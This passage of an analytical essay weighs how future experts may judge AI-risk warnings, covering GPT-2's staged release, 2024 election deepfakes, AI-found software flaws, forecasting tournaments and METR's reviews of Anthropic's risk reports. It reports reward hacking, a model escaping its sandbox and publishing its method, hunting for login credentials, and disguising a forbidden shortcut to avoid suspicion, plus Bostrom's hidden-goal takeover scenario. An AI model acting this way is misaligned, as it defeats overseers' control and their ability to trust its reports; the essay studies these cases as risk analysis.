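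Delaying GPT-2's full release did little harm, since researchers waited only nine months for a model that was soon out of date. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the delay wasn't very useful in itself because others could easily replicate GPT-2, but that it might set a useful precedent. Staged releases can also fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI tried to release an image generator in stages in 2022, but that the model leaked 12 days after the first stage.

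OpenAI later joined the critics of its decision when its *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". It said that at the time of GPT-2 the company had expected AI to reach human level in a sudden jump, which would make practising on weak systems the only way to prepare. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release, disputed this, saying that "none" of the caution depended on expecting a sudden jump (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

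The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. In it, OpenAI gave misuse of the text as the reason and didn't mention a jump, although it called the decision an experiment that might help with later models. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI sells models that a more cautious company might hold back.

### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

Countries with more than 41 per cent of the world's population were due to vote in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying them. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI fakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote.

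The fear that AI disinformation would sway elections had some basis. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, though nobody has shown that the recording was the reason. But Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* pointed out, before most of the 2024 voting, that people had been predicting a "disinformation nightmare" for a year and it had not yet arrived.

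Fakes did appear. In January 2024, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Biden won it easily anyway. The political consultant who commissioned the calls said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. Donald Trump later shared an AI-generated picture of Taylor Swift endorsing him.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case on *WIRED* magazine's list of AI use in the 2024 elections. They concluded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Half the uses weren't deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the wider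 evidence and found that traditional influences on voters had overshadowed any effect of AI.

These studies are good evidence against the large effect that Jourová's comparison implied, but they can't rule out a small one. A list of known fakes leaves out any that nobody noticed. An ordinary opinion poll has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and Trump won Wisconsin by less than one point. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* adds that researchers know little about local races, where some had expected AI to matter more.

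*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a study in which 27,000 people in 27 countries found AI-generated fake news more believable than human-made fake news and were more willing to share it. Persuasive fakes can still have little effect on an election, because they have to reach undecided voters and compete with everything else those voters hear. People could also already produce plenty of false stories without AI.

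AI fakes may have done a different kind of harm. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that fakes are more likely to damage trust in elections and the media than to change opinions of a candidate. They also make it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made with AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that people in Taiwan and India used AI more widely than journalists and fact-checkers had expected, including to promote candidates openly and drown out opposing views.

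*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes several government responses. In February 2024 American regulators ruled that existing law on automated calls covered AI voices, and they later fined the New Hampshire consultant $6 million. This was a sensible response to a real fraud and needed no new law. India's election commission told parties to remove fakes within three hours of learning about them, which left little time to check whether something was satire. The European Union's rule requiring labels on deepfakes did not apply until August 2026.

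These measures probably do not explain why the feared effect didn't appear. The European rule came too late, and none of the measures would have stopped people from making equally deceptive material without AI. Unlike ozone depletion, this danger does not seem to be one that governments averted.

### Systems that pursue the wrong goal

Researchers train many AI systems by rewarding them for good results, and a system can learn to get the reward without doing what its makers wanted. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, and so switches off its vision. Later that year OpenAI reported a real case, in which a program rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

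The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system with the wrong goal might behave well while it was weak, because it would expect people to correct it if it misbehaved, and then take control once it was too capable for anyone to stop.

The smaller prediction has come true many times. The Decoder describes three incidents that the AI company Anthropic recorded while using early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally. In one, the model got out of its closed environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites. In another, it searched running programs for login details to messaging services. In the third, it obtained the answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then tried to make its own answer less accurate to avoid suspicion.

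The model that tried to hide what it had done is more worrying than the boat, because people who hope to use AI to make later AI safe need to be able to trust its reports. But a model can disguise a single shortcut without having a lasting goal, let alone a plan to take control.

The escape looks more like what Bostrom feared, since a system trying to avoid correction would have to get beyond its makers' control. But the model then published its method, and a system hiding its intentions until nobody could stop it would have kept the method secret.

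Anthropic reports that the finished model misbehaved less often than earlier ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but that its failures could do more damage because it was more capable. If so, misbehaviour doesn't have to become more frequent as models improve. However, Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it would have missed any misbehaviour the model hid successfully.

The word "misaligned" can refer to these failures or to the predicted catastrophe, so it can be unclear which one someone means when they say that misalignment has been "proved". OpenAI's 2025 statement uses the word for any behaviour that conflicts with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, which includes a badly handled email and an attempt to take over the world.

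The 2016 warning was reasonable because it described a specific mechanism that researchers could test. Some of the work done in response has clearly been worthwhile. OpenAI wrote in a 2022 review that customers strongly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had developed mainly as research into controlling future AI. OpenAI and MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction, disagree about whether such methods will work on systems far more capable than people. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that OpenAI's plan rests on unproven assumptions. The model misbehavior observed over the past ten years can't settle this disagreement.

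### Cyberattacks

In February 2018 Brundage and 25 other researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper, so more people could carry them out against more targets. The report covered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. When those five years ended, AI was still of little use for breaking into computers without expert help.

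Three years later it was very useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

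Mythos Preview could also attack software whose makers had already fixed every known flaw. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, it took full control of ten such programs, which the previous model had managed only once. These are Anthropic's own results, but The Decoder reports that people outside the company had noticed a similar change. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports of flaws.

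Taking control of one program in a test is easier than robbing or shutting down a company, which may have other defences and staff who notice the intrusion. The results therefore show what the model can do, but not that anyone has used it to do harm.

The known harm is much smaller. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese government had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. This was a serious crime, and the software carried out most of the operation. But the most expensive cyberattack on record, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage without modern AI.

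The same figure gives a rough idea of whether Anthropic's response was worthwhile. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain public software. If the only loss at stake is one attack as bad as NotPetya, the programme pays for itself if it cuts the chance of that attack by about 1 percentage point. This estimate leaves out the losses to honest users who had to wait, but also the many smaller attacks that the repairs may prevent.

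If companies repair the flaws in time and little goes wrong, later experts may find this warning as hard to judge as the Y2K warnings. But software makers often publish the flaws they fix, which will give these experts evidence that critics of Y2K spending lacked. Security experts could sample the flaws that AI found, estimate how long each would otherwise have stayed hidden, and work out what an attacker could have done with it.

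### The tournament of 2022

Warnings about AI are more urgent if AI improves quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects.

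In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one of the organisers explains the four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw another team's forecasts. At every stage, participants could revise their forecasts and had to give reasons. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions that would take decades to answer.

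| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The table's estimates for AI and nuclear war come from experts on each subject. The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural dangers, which have a long record, so the experts were not more alarmed about everything.

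Four months of discussion and cash prizes for persuasive arguments changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm their views once there was less risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

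The experts' figures also may not represent the view of experts in general. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks especially seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts who signed up dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusual. Answers can also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds.

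By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
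| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four results all depended on how fast language models improved. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by only about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

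The experts may have done better partly because they expected fast progress in technology generally. The median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a rule that assumed current trends would continue.

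The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-run risks, so these results don't show who is right about extinction. That may be because 38 questions are too few, or because predicting a test score in 2024 takes different skills from predicting whether humanity will lose control of AI.

The results give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates if these were low because they expected slow progress. But superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about more than speed. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human workers cheaply in every job would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.225 per cent for extinction caused by AI to 1 per cent for extinction from any cause. The median AI expert's rose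 from 2 to 6 per cent, which was still six times the superforecaster's.

The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and experts gave it 9 per cent.

### When one step comes true

Some of these verdicts have changed quickly. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said in 2026 that he and his colleagues had been getting "AI slop", security reports that were obviously wrong, until the reports suddenly became good. The software writer Simon Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, the old complaint about GPT-2, but he expected that Anthropic's caution about Mythos Preview was justified. There was alarm about AI's influence before the 2024 elections, but later studies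 found that people had overestimated it.

A warning that looked foolish can therefore become respectable when one of its predictions comes true. The more surprising that prediction was, the more credibility the rest of the warning gains. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps: AI systems acquire goals their makers didn't intend, they hide this, they become able to defeat human defences, and people fail to stop them in time. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

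| | Unintended goals | Hiding them | Defeating defences | People fail to stop them | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 90% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 10.8% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

If the first step is confirmed, the warner's estimate rises only from 10.8 to 12 per cent, because the warner already expected it. The sceptic's estimate rises fivefold, but only to 0.5 per cent. The confirmation fits the warner's forecast better than the sceptic's, but they still disagree about almost everything that follows.

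The evidence may also confirm less than the argument requires. A model that cheats on a coding task has done something its makers didn't want, but the first step requires a goal that lasts across many situations. The German forest scientists were right that sulphur dioxide kills conifers, but that didn't show that every forest in the country was dying. But one piece of evidence can also bear on several steps. Because Mythos Preview tried to disguise its forbidden shortcut, the sceptic should raise the figure for hiding as well.

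After the tournament, Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. They spent 50 to 100 hours looking into the subject and searching for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. The best question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics gave a 1 per cent chance that independent testers would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and said they would raise their estimate of the risk to 1 per cent if that happened.

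## What later experts may conclude about AI risk

Experts have raised their expectations of AI in the past year, but the typical expert still thinks it probably won't cause a global catastrophe. The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters who regularly answer new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026. One question was whether AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's probabilities.

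| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while "rapid" progress means it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent. The experts in the 2022 tournament had said 20 per cent without assuming rapid progress, so the newer panel isn't obviously more alarmed. But the two groups had different members, and the 2022 experts may have been unusually worried.

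The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance.

The overall risk of catastrophe depends on how likely rapid progress is, and the panel's answer is easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of them would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But panellists could all give that answer while being certain that most of them would not choose "rapid progress". The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

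Older surveys of AI researchers gave similar estimates of the danger. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI, although one way for such a disaster to happen cannot be more likely than the disaster itself. Experts judging the Cuban missile crisis made a similar mistake when they considered particular kinds of war separately.

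### Why the two sides stay apart

In 2023, Karger and his colleagues asked 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical of the risk, to forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

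The organisers also measured how far the answers to particular questions would be likely to narrow the disagreement. They took a typical pair, one from each group, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. By the participants' own forecasts, the most useful question with an answer by 2030 would close about 5 per cent of that gap, leaving about 21.5 points. That question was whether models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, and it was to be answered by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Even if such a finding made a sceptic ten times as worried, the gap would narrow by less than a point.

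The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI will far surpass people, and whether it would kill nearly everyone or do less harm. A panel in 2100 could call the warnings overblown while most of its members still expected AI to do terrible damage later.

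In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions by asking 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their minds about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. They turned the answers from these interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely many of the events were, and how high they would consider the risk if each event did or didn't happen.

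A question scores well if its answer would change a forecaster's estimate a lot and the forecaster isn't already nearly sure of that answer. The scores are percentages of what a forecaster would gain by learning whether extinction will occur. The best question, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and people will fail to respond effectively, scored 6.3 per cent, while the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28 per cent. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

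That is a large improvement, though it rests on only eight people's guesses about how their opinions would change. The superforecasters tended to care most about visible harm, while the specialists cared more about how capable AI becomes and whether its makers can control it. A future panel of specialists may therefore reach a firm verdict based on laboratory results that generalist forecasters find unconvincing.

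### Five possible outcomes

If someone polls experts in 2060 on whether the AI warnings of 2023 were justified, the answer will depend partly on which of five outcomes has occurred. If two descriptions fit, the earlier one in this list applies.

If AI has killed more than a tenth of humanity, any surviving experts will almost certainly call the warnings justified, though there will be no verdict if nobody survives. They may even credit people who warned of a quite different mechanism. The experts may have few records to work with, and they may disagree about whether to blame the AI or the people using it.

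**Serious but limited harm.** If an AI disaster killed thousands of people, investigators would have computer logs and perhaps the system itself to examine. The verdict on earlier warnings should then depend on whether the disaster had the cause people had warned about. If a hospital's software gives patients the wrong doses, that supports warnings about careless use but is little evidence about whether AI will seize power. Many people will probably not separate these two warnings, so "justified" is the likelier verdict. Gradual harm would be harder to assess. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, and the panel's median forecast for 2031 is $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Later experts will see the losses under only one rate of progress and will have to estimate what they would have been under the other.

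If safeguards are strong and no catastrophe occurs, the preparedness paradox applies, and experts may divide as they did over Y2K. They could find out what the safeguards prevented if companies had recorded the dangerous actions the safeguards blocked, or had tested the same models without them. Governments may also impose safeguards, since the median expert gives a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

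If AI causes no catastrophe even though safeguards are weak, that would be the best evidence against the warnings, much as the absence of epidemics after laboratories relaxed their rules was evidence against the fear of recombinant DNA. Experts would probably call the warnings overblown, and they would be right, provided that the AI systems were powerful enough to do what people had feared and that catastrophe wasn't avoided only by luck.

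AI might stop improving before it reaches the abilities that the warnings described. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in spring 2026 gave a 20 per cent chance that most panellists would not agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as an affordable system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. AI could be very powerful without meeting that definition, so the chance of a stall is presumably below 20 per cent. If progress did stall, later experts would probably call the warnings overblown, although nobody would have tested what happens when machines surpass people.

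### An illustrative calculation

The law of total probability combines these outcomes into one forecast. If *V* is a majority verdict that the warnings were justified, and *S*₁ to *S*₅ are the five outcomes, then

P(*V*) = P(*S*₁) P(*V* | *S*₁) + … + P(*S*₅) P(*V* | *S*₅).

The numbers in the next two tables are illustrative and don't come from surveys. We assume at first that some experts survive any catastrophe.

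| Outcome by 2060 | Chance of outcome | Chance of "justified" if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| Serious but limited harm | 30% | 70% | 21% |
| No catastrophe, strong safeguards | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| No catastrophe, weak safeguards | 25% | 15% | 3.75% |
| Stalled progress | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 43.5% |

Nearly half of the total comes from limited harm and about a ninth from catastrophe. Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

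| Change | New chance of "justified" |
|---|---|
| Double the chance of catastrophe to 10%, shrinking the others in proportion | 46% |
| After limited harm, the chance of "justified" is 40% instead of 70% | 35% |
| After strong safeguards, the chance of "justified" is 80% instead of 50% | 51% |
| Ask only whether the warnings were reasonable when made, with chances of 95, 90, 80, 50 and 40% | 70% |

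The forecast depends most on the wording of the question and least on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, a sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent, and they agree about everything else in the first table. Their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 250, but the worried person should put the chance of a "justified" verdict at 54 per cent and the sceptic should put it at 41 per cent. If any catastrophe would kill all the experts, and both people are forecasting only the verdict of a poll that takes place, both should say 41 per cent, so a market on that verdict could not reveal which of them was right about the danger.

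### Whether a reassuring verdict should reassure us now

It is plausible but far from certain that later experts will call the fear of AI overblown, which someone might offer as a reason to worry less now. With the illustrative numbers, there is a 56.5 per cent chance that the majority will not call the warnings justified, and that includes the chance that most experts will be undecided.

The argument also assumes that later experts will judge how large the danger was in 2023, but they may instead base their verdict on what happened afterwards. If no catastrophe occurs, they may call a warning overblown even if it gave catastrophe only a 5 per cent chance. They will know much more about AI than people do now, but they may have lost some of the evidence, and hindsight bias may affect how they interpret the rest.

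Later experts may judge today's worry about AI overblown partly because that worry led people to build safeguards. A forecast of that verdict therefore doesn't justify relaxing now, because people who expect 2060 to be safe may build weaker safeguards, and the forecast would then no longer hold.

Even if the expected verdict justifies a lower estimate of the risk, it may not justify doing less about it. Many sceptics in the 2023 exercise regarded their own estimates as worryingly high. If the estimated chance of a catastrophe falls from 5 to 1 per cent, a precaution that cuts the risk by a given proportion becomes worth a fifth as much. A precaution that takes little money or effort could still easily be worthwhile, while a long halt to AI research might not be.

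### The reflection principle

A more careful version of the argument relies on the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. It holds that if you learned that your future self would give a claim *A* the probability *x*, you should give it that probability now:

P(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

It follows that your present probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each one. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent. She expects to lower this to 6.2 per cent if a certain research result appears, which has a 20 per cent chance, and otherwise to raise it to 29.7 per cent. Her present estimate is consistent, because

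0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

If the average had come to 15 per cent, she would already have a reason to think that 25 was too high.

The principle works only if your future self will have all your present evidence, will reason well from it, and will still be alive to hold an opinion. The philosopher William Talbott pointed out that he remembered having spaghetti for dinner on a particular evening and would probably have forgotten it a year later, but this gave him no reason to doubt it while he still remembered.

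The principle fails if we poll only survivors. Suppose someone gives human extinction a 20 per cent chance. If it doesn't happen, everyone will later be sure that it didn't, so the average later belief among survivors will be 0 per cent. That average would be the same if the true risk were 1 or 90 per cent. Averaging over every possible future would give the right answer, but nobody would be alive to poll in the futures where extinction happens.

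Hindsight bias causes a smaller error, which a forecaster could in principle correct. Suppose later experts say the risk was 5 per cent, and hindsight has halved the odds they would otherwise have given. Without the bias, they would have said about 10 per cent. But nobody knows how large the bias will be for experts looking back on AI.

The principle doesn't apply directly to verdicts about whether a warning was reasonable, because such a verdict is not a probability that the harm will happen. If you expect 90 per cent of later experts to call a warning of a 5 per cent risk reasonable, that supports putting the risk at around 5 per cent, not 90. Confusing the two would repeat the mistake about the 23 per cent who were expected to choose "rapid progress".

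### The best case for listening to later experts

Despite these objections, there is a strong reason to care what later experts will think. They will have seen how more capable AI systems behave, and some of what they learn will not depend on whether humanity survives. For example, they may know whether ordinary training reliably gives a system the goals its makers intended. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20 per cent but expects that, by 2035, careful colleagues who had studied such results would put it at 10 per cent on average. That person should lower their estimate now or explain what mistake those colleagues are likely to make.

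People on both sides in the 2023 exercise seem to have accepted this kind of reasoning. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI by 2030. The organisers thought this was mainly because participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

What experts are likely to think later can also be a reason to worry more now. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete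 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, but METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

A well-calibrated group should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. The 2022 tournament's participants also underestimated AI, so forecasters who expect to be surprised in the same direction again should adjust their forecasts now. But these surprises all come from one trend, and faster progress is not the same as greater danger. The panel's median expert thinks faster progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely this century, though forecasters' accuracy about near-term progress has so far been almost no help in judging whose long-run estimates are right.

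### What Mazur's signs suggest

Mazur found that health warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and when the news was not already full of similar dangers. AI warnings meet the first condition if we judge them by their current supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, both say that it could cause human extinction. Researchers at universities and AI companies have also published experiments in which systems pursued goals that their makers didn't intend.

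The warnings look weaker when judged by their origins. Much of the early argument that AI could cause human extinction came from Bostrom, a philosopher, and from MIRI, an independent institute founded in 2000 to speed up AI, which only later turned to its dangers. Some later support comes from companies that may benefit when people think their products are extraordinarily powerful. But these companies also risk stricter regulation by supporting the warnings, so it is hard to know whether doing so serves their interests.

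The result of the second sign depends on when a warning first appeared. In 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the news contained little about dangerous AI, which counts in favour of the book's warning. By the spring of 2023 newspapers were full of AI's dangers, which counts against warnings first made then, but not against older ones that reporters had only just noticed.

Mazur's signs can't change the estimate much in either direction. He studied 31 warnings, mostly about products and practices that already existed, whereas the worst fears about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. Even if a favourable sign doubled the odds, an estimate of 5 per cent would rise only to about 9.5 per cent.

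### Records that later judges will need

Later experts could judge AI warnings much better if people now recorded why they thought the danger was large or small, as well as how large they thought it was. For example, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

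Later experts will care more about the reason given for "low" than about the word itself. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm may be followed by one that can. If much more capable models have caused no disaster by 2035, experts won't be able to say the models were too weak, and will have to credit better training, safeguards or luck. If a disaster has happened by then, reviewers will find that experts in 2026 already knew their reassurance was temporary.

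A record can also show that someone reached the right conclusion on poor evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the claim. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It found that Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Judging the claim only by whether the catastrophe happened would give Anthropic too much credit.

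Reviews like these are more useful as a series, because later experts can see how the reasons changed. METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about two earlier models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. That disagreement may be easier to settle later than the one about extinction, since researchers can look back at how fast the work was going.

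The company's own claims are harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) helpfully divides its argument into numbered claims and lists its limitations, such as the possibility that models' abilities will change suddenly as they grow. But it also claims that a severe, pervasive and so far unknown form of misalignment is "very unlikely". This could mean 5 per cent or one in a million, and later experts will have the same trouble judging it that Neustadt and Fineberg had with the "strong possibility" of swine flu. The claim would be easier to judge if the company gave a probability and said what observation would make it abandon the claim.

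Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about the danger of losing control of AI are generally too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and notice which evaluators are too friendly to the companies. She also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training in 2026 after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. If nothing worse happens, later experts will need the details of those incidents to work out what the delays prevented.

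Companies have a reason to keep some of this secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving away information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so later experts will at least know what to ask for. The reason for secrecy will weaken as the methods go out of date. Anthropic could therefore give the full evidence to an independent archive now, to be released on a fixed date, with copies in more than one country so that no single company or government could withdraw it.
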